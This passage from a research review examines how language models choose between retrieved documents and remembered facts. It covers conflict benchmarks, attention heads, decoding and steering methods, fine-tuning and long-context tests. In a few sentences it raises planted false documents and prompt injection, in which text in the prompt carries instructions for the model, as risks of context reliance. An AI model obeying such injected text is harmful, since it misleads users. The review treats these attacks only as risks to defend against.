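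Models also chose the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answer, by 1 to 4.5 points for every 10 points of extra probability, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used confidence to choose between a model's answers with and without the document. They ranked the model's confidence in each answer against its confidence in other answers given under the same condition, and kept the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of answers that wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while the share that wrongly kept to memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

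Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the documents are right. The reported shares give equal weight to conflicts where the document is right and conflicts where memory is right. At the same error rates, the correction would do more harm than good if the document were right in more than about three-quarters of conflicts. If it were right in 95% of them, the combined rate of these two kinds of error would rise from about 7% to 17%.

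Whether a model follows the document or its own knowledge also depends on the kind of question. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on translations of PopQA and StrategyQA into ten languages. When a model's closed-book answer was right and a document in the same language was false, the model kept the right answer 13.4% of the time on PopQA and 28.4% on StrategyQA. When the closed-book answer was wrong and the document was true, the models corrected themselves more than 80% of the time on both datasets.

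Zhao and colleagues take the higher figure on StrategyQA as a sign that models are less likely to abandon conclusions they reach through several steps of reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the models fail to draw the right inference from the evidence. Because the questions have true-or-false answers, that failure can look the same as keeping a remembered answer. The prompts also told the models to answer from the context, so a model that kept a true answer was not following the instructions.

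Differences between languages were fairly small on PopQA, from 10.7% in Afrikaans to 16.4% in Chinese. Models differed more. On StrategyQA in English, Aya-Expanse-8B kept its right answer 11.8% of the time, while Qwen3-80B did so 51.4% of the time. When the question and document were in different languages, Zhao and colleagues found that for reasoning questions the document's influence seemed to depend on the amount of training text in its language, and for names it seemed to depend on whether the two languages shared an alphabet. The explanation for reasoning questions is shaky, because they class Bengali as lower-resource in one passage and high-resource in another.

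### Conflicts in retrieved text

All of these experiments created conflicts using translated, edited or selected passages. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked how closely such material resembles what a search returns. They collected 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had examined and up to five passages for each, one from the fact-checkers' summary and the rest from web searches. Human annotators marked whether each of the 5,490 passages supported the claim, refuted it or left the matter open. Half of the passages had no clear stance or too little information to decide. Artificial conflict tests leave out such passages, because their documents always contain an answer.

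To count conflicts, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge each claim without evidence and compared its verdict with the passages. The verdict conflicted with 58.09% of the supporting passages. It conflicted with 97.41% of supporting passages in CounterFact, a set of template sentences with false facts, and with 71.16% of refuting passages in the dataset built by Xie and colleagues. Augenstein's statement that conflicts are rare in retrieved text comes from this study, but 58% is not rare. The rate for ordinary questions could be much lower, because the 58% covers only passages with a clear supporting stance and fact-checkers tend to choose doubtful or surprising claims. The study does show that artificial tests contain more conflict than its search results did.

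The study also measured how far each passage moved the model's verdict. For each of the three possible verdicts $t$ (true, false or none), it took the change in probability when evidence $E$ accompanied claim $C$, as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

$$\Delta(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{P(t\mid C,E)-P(t\mid C)}{1-P(t\mid C)} & \text{if the probability rises}\\[2ex]\dfrac{P(t\mid C,E)-P(t\mid C)}{P(t\mid C)} & \text{if it falls}\end{cases}$$

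The passage's score is the average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for verdicts that the passage counts against, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the model's probability for "true" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while "false" rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and "none" stays at 0.1. The changes are −0.5, about 0.43 and 0, so the score is about 0.31. Unlike the persuasion score of Du and colleagues, this score shows whether the model moved in the direction the evidence supports.

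In the artificial datasets, refuting passages often pushed the models the wrong way, towards the claim. Retrieved refuting passages seldom did this, but retrieved supporting passages influenced the models less than artificial ones did. No single feature of a passage, such as its length or the number of words it shared with the claim, predicted its influence well. Refuting passages from fact-checking sites had more effect than others, perhaps because these sites address the claim directly and assertively. Hagström and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, on one task. Still, their results suggest that a model that accepts 99% of one-line falsehoods may not treat a page of search results the same way.

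### Which source ought to win?

Augenstein points out that researchers have paid little attention to when a document should override memory. Most of the conflict studies assume an answer in how they score results.

The case for following the document is strongest when the model cannot have learned the answer in training. A model that finished training before July 2026 can learn that Spain are world champions only from a document, and GPT-4o's score on news questions rose from 8.8% to 97.1% when it was given one. The case is even clearer for private documents. A tenant who asks about the notice period in a lease wants the figure in that lease, so a model that gives the customary period has failed, even if nearly every other lease uses it.

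A model's memory can also be wrong. Without a document, the models that Jeripity Venkata tested answered between 39.6% and 62.0% of the questions correctly. On the rest, both the false sentence and the model's own answer were wrong, so resisting the document did not improve accuracy.

A careful reader would distrust other documents, such as a leaflet with a misplaced zero in the dose or a web page that recommends motor oil for toothache. Wu and colleagues mention headlines about Google's AI search summaries telling people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned mistaken or satirical pages. Someone may also plant false text where a search system will find it. Sun and colleagues warn that pushing models to rely more on context could make them more vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which text in the prompt contains instructions for the model to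 carry out. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, but did not test this against an attacker.

A simple calculation gives the document a good deal of the ground. Suppose that documents are right with probability $r$ and memory with probability $m$, independently of each other. When only one of them is right, following the document is the better bet if

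$$r(1-m) > m(1-r), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad r > m.$$

GPT-4o answered 57.8% of the drug-dose questions correctly without a document. If 95% of the leaflets in a collection were right, the leaflet would be right and the model's memory wrong in about 40% of cases, and the reverse would be true in about 3%. A pharmacist's assistant that always followed the leaflet would therefore answer more questions correctly than one that always relied on its memory.

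But the calculation counts all errors equally, even though a tenfold overdose is worse than a slightly outdated dose. It also assumes that errors occur at a steady rate. An attacker chooses which documents to falsify, so a collection can be 99% accurate overall and still be wrong on the question the attacker targeted.

Ideally, a model would follow good documents and reject bad ones, but the signals in these experiments can't reliably separate the two. An older model may have learned that Argentina won the most recent World Cup final. A true report that Spain won the 2026 final and a forged report that Croatia did would both be plausible and contradict that answer, and the model would be equally confident in it in both cases. If the model rejects the forged report because of what it learned, it will reject the true one for the same reason. Absurd errors are easier to catch, but people are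 likely to miss the plausible ones too. Information beyond the two conflicting answers, such as the report's date, its publisher or a second independent source, would help more.

Whether a model should follow the document depends as much on the user's question as on the document's quality. Suppose a leaflet misprints a maximum dose of 30 mg as 300 mg. The right answer is 300 mg for a proofreader who asks what maximum the leaflet gives, but that answer could be dangerous for a patient who asks how much is safe to take. The document and the model's memory are the same in both cases, so no fixed preference for one source can be right in both.

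Following the document therefore works as a standard for questions about what a document contains, but not as a general standard of reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed lone false sentences 99.1% of the time, which is excellent if the test measures reading but alarming if it measures resistance to misinformation. The prompts in that condition did not specify which was wanted. Evaluators who report such a rate should state whether the questions were about the text or about the world.

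Often the best answer uses both the document and the model's memory. The model could tell the proofreader that the leaflet gives 300 mg and add that this looks ten times too high. It could tell the patient not to rely on the leaflet's figure and to check with a pharmacist. A model with outdated memory would attach needless warnings to true news, and the results of Sun and colleagues suggest that some models rarely report a disagreement even when asked to reflect both sides, but this approach keeps the two sources separate. In contextual question answering, the model should report what the document says, and may use its memory to add a warning but not to silently replace the answer.

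## What decides between document and memory inside the model, and can it be changed?

Developers can prompt a model to report what a document contains, but instructions don't always work. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for the parts that produce the document's answer and the parts that produce the answer remembered from training, and have tried to strengthen or weaken them.

At each layer $\ell$, the attention heads and the feed-forward block both add a vector to a token's hidden state:

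$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}.$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{\ell}$ is the output of its feed-forward block. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the hidden state is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each head or block contributed to each candidate answer.

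*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in three stages. An example prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:".

1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add related information to the hidden states of the names in the prompt.
2. Attention heads then carry the question to the last token, first what it asks for (a capital) and then whom it concerns (Poland).
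3. In the later layers, some heads copy "London" from the document to the last token, while others bring in the recalled answer, "Warsaw".

Both answers end up in the same hidden state, and the model gives the one with the higher logit. Suppose the copying heads add 4 to the logit of "London" and recall adds 3 to that of "Warsaw". The model answers "London". If another head subtracts 2 from "London", the model answers "Warsaw", even though recall still adds only 3.

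*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that models recall a fact by adding together the contributions of several separate mechanisms, none of them sufficient alone. Removing one of them may therefore weaken the memory without erasing it.

### Heads that copy and heads that recall

An estimate of a head's contribution only suggests what the head does. Researchers test whether the head matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

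Jin and colleagues first switched off whole blocks in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using questions about capitals that the models could answer without a document. Switching off feed-forward blocks changed the probability of the answer a lot in the early layers and very little in the late ones. Switching off attention blocks had the most effect in the middle and late layers.

They then stopped the last token from receiving information from particular words. When GPT-2 XL was answering from memory, blocking the false capital made the remembered answer more likely, but blocking the country's name in the false sentence made that answer less likely. So the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" supplied a competing answer but also helped the model recall the true one.

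In another test, the prompt contained one sentence with the true capital and one with a false capital. GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it now mostly copied the name from the prompt instead of recalling it. A researcher who looked only at the answers could easily have labelled them "memory".

Yu and colleagues had already shown how much a single head can do. They estimated the contributions of all 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, using 100 prompts that the model answered from memory and 100 that it answered from the document. They then multiplied the output of the most promising heads by various constants. Multiplying the output of one "memory head" by −0.7 raised document answers from 26% to 86.2% on the full set of capital-city prompts, and cut memory answers from 43% to 4%. (The paper's abstract gives 88% for the first result.)

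A negative multiplier reverses a head's contribution rather than just removing it, so the head makes the remembered capital less likely. The experiment shows that one head can control the answer, but it exaggerates what that head normally does. Amplifying the same head had a much weaker effect, raising memory answers only from 43% to 50%.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) found a more effective way to bring back the remembered answer. It used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false name in 96% of 10,000 cases. Two of the model's 144 attention heads accounted for about 70% of the total effect against the false name.

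These two heads attended to "Google", the false name in the prompt, and lowered its logit rather than retrieving "Apple". Removing both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false name by five raised the share to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share of true answers from 30% to about 50%.

A later experiment supports the idea that these heads suppress copying and do little for recall. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 small then gave 2,158 true answers and 2,171 copied ones. Amplifying the two heads reduced the copied answers to 175 but raised the true ones only to 2,751, while about 1,400 answers matched neither source. True answers made up 94%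 of those that matched either source but only 64% of the total, so leaving out the unmatched answers would make the method look much better than it is.

### The same heads on other prompts

The evidence is mixed on whether a model has a fixed set of memory heads and context heads. If it did, an engineer could find them once and adjust them for every task.

Yu and colleagues examined the weights of their memory head and found that it mainly promoted words related to geography. When they applied the same multiplier on CounterFact, which covers many other subjects, document answers and memory answers both became less common and more answers matched neither. The head had evidently helped with capitals rather than with memory in general.

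Jin and colleagues were more optimistic. They identified heads using questions about capitals, and switching off those heads also shifted answers to questions about official languages, countries and continents. They call the heads universal, but all of these questions concern geography, so the result doesn't contradict the finding of Yu and colleagues. The method also had less effect beyond capitals. In GPT-2 XL, it raised the share of answers from memory by 39 percentage points on capitals but by only 14 on countries and 12 on continents.

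The effect of the heads that Ortu and colleagues found also depends on the subject. When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the GPT-2 prompts by topic, more than half concerned vehicles or electronics. Nearly all of these were about which company made a product, and the product's name often began with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Amplifying the two heads made the model give mostly true answers in these two categories and in a third, internet and telecoms. In all the others, the model still mostly copied the false answer.

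The reproduction also found a problem with the original data. Ortu and colleagues reported using only facts that the models completed correctly without the false sentence, but Pythia did so for 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts and GPT-2 for only 5,179. The main findings held in both models after Dotsinski and colleagues corrected this, but they did not carry over well to Llama 3.1 8B. Neither switching off its strongest copying head nor amplifying the two heads that most favoured the true answer had much effect, and the share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22%. Either more heads are involved in this newer model, or the method failed to find the right ones.

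Li, Chen and Tong's *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), as Fouilhé and colleagues summarize it, found that a small change in how strongly the document and memory disagree can turn a context head into a memory head, or the reverse. The effect of changing several heads together also did not always equal the sum of their separate effects. "Memory head" is therefore best understood as describing what a head does on a certain kind of prompt, so it is risky to find heads using one-line falsehoods about capitals and then switch them off in a system that answers questions about contracts.

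*ReDeEP* (2024) studies the two contributions in answers from RAG systems, a setting closer to ordinary use. It scores the model's use of the document and its use of parametric memory separately, then enters both scores into a regression that predicts hallucination. Using both scores matters because a model can tend to draw more on memory when it draws less on the document, so a high memory score may partly reflect low use of the document. On two datasets, the combined method detected hallucinations better than methods that did not separate the two influences.

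Such a prediction is weaker evidence about causes than the effect of changing the model. *ReDeEP* also includes an intervention, called AARF, meant to make answers more truthful, and uses GPT-4o to judge the results. A judge model can also have conflicts between document and memory, as the toothache question showed, so human marking would make such results more convincing.

### Where the two answers separate

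Fouilhé and colleagues asked at what point in the network one answer pulls ahead. They used a method called the logit lens, which takes the hidden state after each layer and converts it to logits as if it were the final one. For each layer they calculated

$$\Delta_\ell = \log P_\ell(\text{document answer}) - \log P_\ell(\text{memory answer}),$$

averaged over 500 prompts about capitals. They did this for all their models, with and without an irrelevant paragraph before the question, and with the false statement either affirmed or denied. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

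This fits the other evidence that late attention heads matter most, but it doesn't prove that the choice between document and memory happens there. The logit lens detects an answer only once it is in a form that the model's final step could decode, so earlier layers may already contain the deciding information in a form the lens can't detect. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be unreliable in early layers.

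The readout also differs between models of similar size. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found almost no sign of either answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final logit appeared in the last layer. This jump, which they could not explain, suggests that the lens was missing part of the process.

### Does the unedited model use the same directions?

Changing a model's hidden states can change its answers even if the change resembles nothing the model does on its own. A change in the answer therefore doesn't by itself show how the model normally chooses between document and memory. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) designed an experiment to address this problem in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*

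One experiment presented the same false claim with different degrees of authority, such as "The grass is definitely purple" and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." The model then had to choose the colour of grass from 12 options. Models followed the document much more often when the prompt stated the claim as definite. The aim was to find which part of the hidden state produced this difference.

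The researchers computed a candidate "authority direction" by subtracting the average hidden state for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority prompts. In these prompts the document agreed with the model's memory, so the direction could not simply have encoded which of two conflicting answers the model was about to give.

They then paired conflict prompts that made the same claim with different authority, and swapped the components of their hidden states along this direction. If $s$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $z = s \cdot h$ is a prompt's value along it, a low-authority prompt received its partner's value like this:

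$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s.$$

Everything else in the hidden state stayed the same. The researchers repeated the swap at eight layers and also did the reverse, giving low-authority values to high-authority prompts. Unlike ordinary steering, the swap inserts only values the model produced itself.

They summarized the effect as

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L\leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H\leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L},$$

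where $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the normal rates of following the document with high and low authority, and the other two terms are the rates after the swaps. Gap closure was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

These percentages add the effects of two swaps, so swaps that completely reversed the effect of authority would score 200%. On average, one swap reproduced about 34% of the authority effect in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. The 30–68% range in the paper's abstract is for both swaps combined. The controls were less reassuring in Llama and OLMo than in Qwen, because some random directions that matched the statistical spread of the hidden states had nearly as much effect as the authority direction.

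Still, the experiment is good evidence that Qwen uses something along this direction when it chooses a source. A direction learned from colours did not transfer well to a similar task, in which the model had to say what objects are made of. It closed 9% of the gap there, compared with 57% for a direction learned from materials. The values did transfer, closing 68% of the gap when the researchers inserted values from the colour prompts along the materials direction.

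A third test, with facts about countries and states, shows why a probe can mislead. A direction learned from one set separated high-authority from low-authority prompts in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But changing the hidden states along that direction had almost no effect on the answers at any layer. The comparison with the earlier tests is not entirely fair, because this test changed one layer at a time and they changed eight.

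### Comparing answers with and without the document

The simplest way to shift the balance leaves the inside of the model alone. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, runs the model twice for each token, once with the document and once without it. It then combines the two logits for every possible token $y$:

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+a)\,\text{logit}(y \mid \text{document, question}) - a\,\text{logit}(y \mid \text{question}).$$

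The constant $a$ sets the strength of the correction. With $a = 0$ the model behaves normally. The formula amounts to taking the logit with the document and adding $a$ times the change the document caused.

Suppose an older model receives the report of Spain's World Cup victory, with $a = 0.5$.

| Answer | Logit with the report | Logit without it | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
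| Spain | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.0 = 2.7 |

The report has lowered Argentina's logit by 1.0 and raised Spain's by 1.8, but Argentina still leads narrowly. The correction amplifies both changes, which switches the answer to Spain. In this example, any $a$ above about 0.07 would switch it.

The method can also go wrong when the document and the model's memory agree. For example, a newer model may already have Spain's win in memory. The report raises Spain's logit from 4.5 to 5.0, but it also raises Argentina's from 1.0 to 4.0 because it mentions Argentina as the losing team. Without the correction, the model correctly answers "Spain". With $a = 0.5$, Spain scores 5.25 and Argentina 5.5, so the model wrongly answers "Argentina". The formula boosts any answer the document made more likely, even if the document doesn't support that answer.

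Context-aware decoding also takes more computation because it runs the model twice. But it requires no training and no search for special heads, and it did well when Jin and colleagues compared it with their own method, which prunes heads by setting their output to zero.

To decide which heads to prune, they ran each prompt once as it was and once with a placeholder in place of the false capital. They then reran the original prompt, replacing a single head's output with its output from the placeholder run. The change in the answer showed how much that head contributed. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the document. For the last row, GPT-3.5 rewrote the one-line statements as longer documents.

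| Model | No change | Instruction | Context-aware decoding | Pruning | Pruning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40.8 | 87.5 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 95.1 |
| GPT-J | 62.5 | 64.5 | 89.9 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, longer documents | 4.0 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 85.3 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that pruning clearly beats the alternatives. It was usually the best single method here, but in GPT-2 XL a plain instruction did much better, and in Llama 2 its lead over context-aware decoding was only two or three points. The last row is the strongest case for changing the model's computation, because an instruction achieved nothing there and both other methods worked.

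Every document in this test was false, so a score of 97.4% means that Llama 2 named the wrong capital for 97.4% of the questions it had answered correctly without the document. The same change would make the model almost defenceless against misinformation in a document.

Pruning may also harm other abilities, which nobody has measured properly. Jin and colleagues point out that the heads may have other functions, such as connecting distant parts of a text, and that they did not study what else the model loses. Pruning improved the rate of correct answers by 6.2% on average on 1,000 ordinary questions with retrieved passages, so it evidently did not severely damage the models. But answering questions about a long contract may require abilities that short factual answers don't test.

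### Steering towards the document

Shih and colleagues describe several attempts to control the choice of source by pushing the hidden state along a direction instead of removing heads. Minder and colleagues (2025) identified a single direction that controls how much the model relies on the document versus memory. SpARE, a 2025 method by Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. An engineer can then adjust selected features instead of the whole vector. ContextFocus (2026) steers models towards faithfulness to the document, and SHIFT (2026) adds learned gates that regulate the steering.

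A developer could set the model to rely more on the document in a proofreader's tool, or more on memory in a system that reads unverified web pages. But a fixed setting applies equally to true and false documents. Learned gates could vary the setting from case to case, but they would need a reliable signal of when the document is right.

The authority experiment illustrates the drawback of steering. Shih and colleagues added four times the authority direction to Qwen's hidden states at one layer on low-authority prompts. This raised the rate at which the model followed the prompts' false claims from 14% to 76%. The prompts presented these claims as doubtful, for example as unverified rumours, and steering largely cancelled the effect of that warning. Subtracting three times the direction on high-authority prompts reduced the rate from 90% to 6%. This would protect a model against confident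 falsehoods, but it would also make the model ignore confident reports of new information.

Results outside question answering are more modest. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts in computer code, a realistic problem because programming libraries change after a model's training ends. They asked three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, to write Python functions. They then told the models that a function or operator in their code was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it, and asked again. All three models mostly kept using the old code.

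The larger models followed the prompt more often on code but less often on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, so size alone doesn't determine which source a model uses. The models were also less likely to update code correctly when told the name of a replacement function than when told only that the old function was deprecated, although a human programmer would find the extra information helpful.

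Bae and colleagues trained probes on the question-answering conflicts and tested them on code. Accuracy was mostly close to chance (50%), but reached 80.65% in the best layer of the largest model. A peak found by searching many layers is weaker evidence than the same accuracy in a layer chosen beforehand. Steering improved the success rate by up to 12.6% over a random baseline, and the effect depended on the model, the task and the direction of the change. This was much less control than in the experiments on capitals and colours.

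### Training models to use documents

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, changes the model permanently. Longpre and colleagues had already reduced answers from memory by adding edited passages to the training data. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of including documents in the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. They trained two versions each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, one with relevant documents in the examples and one without.

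On 11 sets of questions with documents, the versions trained with documents scored 5.5 points higher on average, but Qwen's score on HotpotQA, which requires combining several pieces of information, fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. On seven tests of general language understanding, the two versions of Llama 3.1 scored almost the same, at 68.4% and 68.2%.

Training also changed how the models processed the documents. Lee and colleagues checked which part of the text received the most attention as the model wrote each token. The document received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens in the version trained with documents, compared with 23.6% in the other version, which attended more to its own previous words. They also compared Llama 3.1's hidden states with and without a document in the prompt. In the version trained with documents, the similarity dropped to about 0.3 in the first few layers and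 averaged 0.55, compared with an average of 0.83 in the other version. The document therefore changed the computation long before the layers in which Fouilhé and colleagues could read off an answer.

When answering questions without a document, the models trained with documents did worse than those trained without them. This doesn't necessarily mean they had forgotten what they knew, because both versions had received further training, and the one that saw no documents had more reason to memorize the facts in its examples. When Lee and colleagues used false facts for training, the models trained with documents memorized fewer of them and kept more of their original knowledge. Such models may store less of what they read during fine-tuning, which is a disadvantage if the facts are new and true, and an advantage if they are wrong.

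Greater trust in false documents is harder to avoid. Some of the largest gains came on NQ Conflict, which tests whether a model follows documents that contradict real-world facts. Llama 2's score rose from 54.1% to 75.1%, Llama 3.1's from 60.7% to 72.3% and Qwen's from 58.2% to 71.0%. Lee and colleagues count this as better grounding, but the same training would make a model more likely to give a dangerous answer to the patient with the misprinted leaflet.

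Mixing the two kinds of example can help limit the other drawback, weaker answers without a document. Lee and colleagues found that roughly equal shares gave the best balance in a single model. Using two models worked better still, with a simple rule that sent prompts containing a document to one model and all other prompts to the second.

That rule preserves the model's ability to answer from memory but does not protect against a bad document. Any prompt with a document, whether a signed lease or a forged news report, goes to the model more likely to accept what the document says. A rule based on the purpose of the question would suit the proofreader and the patient better, but applying it would require inferring from the user's words which of the two was asking.

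## How well do models find and combine what a document says?

A model that always trusts the document can still misread it. Suppose a landlord's records contain these two passages, several pages apart:

> Ines Varga rents Flat 2 and Tom Birch rents Flat 3. Her lease began on 1 March 2026, and his on 1 May 2026.

> Tenants may sublet after twelve months and keep a pet after six.

A user asks when the tenant of Flat 2 can first get a dog. The answer is 1 September 2026, a date not given in the records. To reach it, the model has to find the rule on pets, work out whose lease "her" refers to, add six months to the start date, and infer that a dog counts as a pet. An error at any of these steps can produce a wrong or useless answer.

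| Step | Error | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the passage | The model uses the rule on subletting | "1 March 2027" |
| Resolving a reference | It uses Birch's start date instead of Varga's | "1 November 2026" |
| Combining passages | It finds the rule but doesn't apply it to the start date | "After six months" |
| Inferring what is unstated | It doesn't connect dogs with pets | "The records do not mention dogs" |

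The wrong dates look as precise as the right one, so a user who hasn't read the records can't spot them. The reply about dogs comes from a failure to understand the rule, though it looks like careful abstention.

### Right answers without reading

Researchers test these steps with collections of documents and questions. HotpotQA, which Yang, Qi and colleagues released in 2018, contains questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia article. One asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* came out. Qasper has 5,049 questions about 1,585 research papers on language processing, and one asks what a paper's "seed lexicon" is. NarrativeQA covers whole books and film scripts, and one question about *Ghostbusters II* asks how Oscar is related to Dana (he is her son).

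Language models have usually seen Wikipedia in training, and probably discussions of *Ghostbusters II*, so they may answer such questions from memory. Some questions also have shortcuts. If only one passage in the prompt names a suitable band, a model can pick that band without working out which musician died. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites a 2019 analysis by Min and colleagues in which a single step of reasoning was enough to answer nearly 61% of HotpotQA's multi-step questions.

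One safeguard is to make the model cite its evidence. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) numbered the lines of each document and required models to return an answer and the lines that supported it. In one example, line 1,284 of a long text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks which character cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. "Stuart" earns full marks only if the model also cites line 1,284. This catches lucky guesses that come with irrelevant citations. But a model could recall an answer and then look for a line that fits, so a correct citation does not prove that the answer came from the document.

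Invented documents are a stronger safeguard. No model can have learned the start date of Ines Varga's lease in training, so a model that gets it right must have used the records or guessed. A model that guesses which of two landlords has more leases, for example, will be right about half the time.

### Longer documents

Many long-document tests hide one relevant sentence, the "needle", in a large amount of irrelevant text, the "haystack". *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study of the effect of position, found that models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of the input than when it was near the beginning or end.

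Models can easily find a "needle", a fact planted in a long text, if it shares words with the question. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this overlap. For example, one needle places a character called Yuki next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half as high as they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the better models, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

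The test therefore depends on parametric memory as well as reading. But GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly on short texts, so it had the necessary knowledge, and its losses came from the longer text. Modarressi and colleagues also found that when a question needed an extra step of inference, the length of the text mattered more than the position of the needle.

How much accuracy models lose as a text gets longer depends on the kind of question. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. On QA-1, a more conventional question-answering test, it fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa and from 85.2% to 75.4% on QA-1. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model represents positions in the text, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score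 at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%, still well below its score with the method at 4,000. Both models are small, so larger ones may lose less accuracy.

Combining facts can be difficult even in a short text. In *NeedleChain* (2025), Moon and Lim made every sentence in the text necessary for the answer. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and three Qwen models did almost perfectly when they only had to find planted facts. When they had to use all the facts, accuracy started to fall beyond about 10 facts and was no longer high at 50, although 50 facts took up only about 500 tokens. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy also fell as the text grew, even though the models could find everything they needed.

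Banerjee and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters. In one test, they hid two invented facts among thousands of others and asked a question that needed both. At 10,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, every frontier model gave the right answer and cited the right lines in at least 98% of trials. The questions were therefore easy, and any errors in longer texts would come from difficulty finding or combining the facts.

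On questions with two needles, models sometimes cited incomplete evidence, which a test that marked only answers would have missed. The share of answers that were right but lacked correct citations also rose when the text contradicted what the models had learned in training. Some of these errors therefore concern context reliance as well as comprehension.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared reading with searching, using 50 questions about news articles. In one condition, the model received every article it needed, along with 20 irrelevant ones. In the other, a search system had to find passages in a collection of 609 articles. The search system was much better at finding at least one relevant passage than at finding all of them, and the passages it missed limited overall accuracy more than the model's reading did. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours reading, because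 the model always had the right articles in that condition. The result still shows that a model may appear to fail at combining two facts because the search supplied only one of them.

### Separating memory, reasoning and instructions

Once the evidence is in the prompt, a wrong answer may still have several causes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to separate them with 9,448 questions in 65 tasks, each meant to test one ability. They distinguish four kinds of error:

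- a knowledge error, when the model's memory contains something wrong or out of date;
- missing knowledge, when its memory lacks the fact;
- a reasoning error, when it has the facts but fails to combine them correctly;
- an instruction error, when it knows and reasons correctly but breaks a rule in the prompt, such as a word limit.

The prompts for the reasoning questions include the necessary premises, so these questions come closest to testing comprehension. The table gives the error rates, in percent, for five of the 24 models.

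| Model | Knowledge error | Missing knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8 | 6.4 | 19.7 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | 5.6 | 24.7 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0 | 7.9 | 28.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | 14.0 | 54.5 | 23.4 |

Reasoning questions had the highest error rate for 23 of the 24 models. Error rates depend on how hard the researchers made each set of questions, so this doesn't mean that reasoning causes most hallucinations in ordinary use. Mathematics and programming account for 792 of the 2,995 reasoning questions, and some of the mathematics comes from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model that fails those questions might still understand an ordinary document such as a lease.

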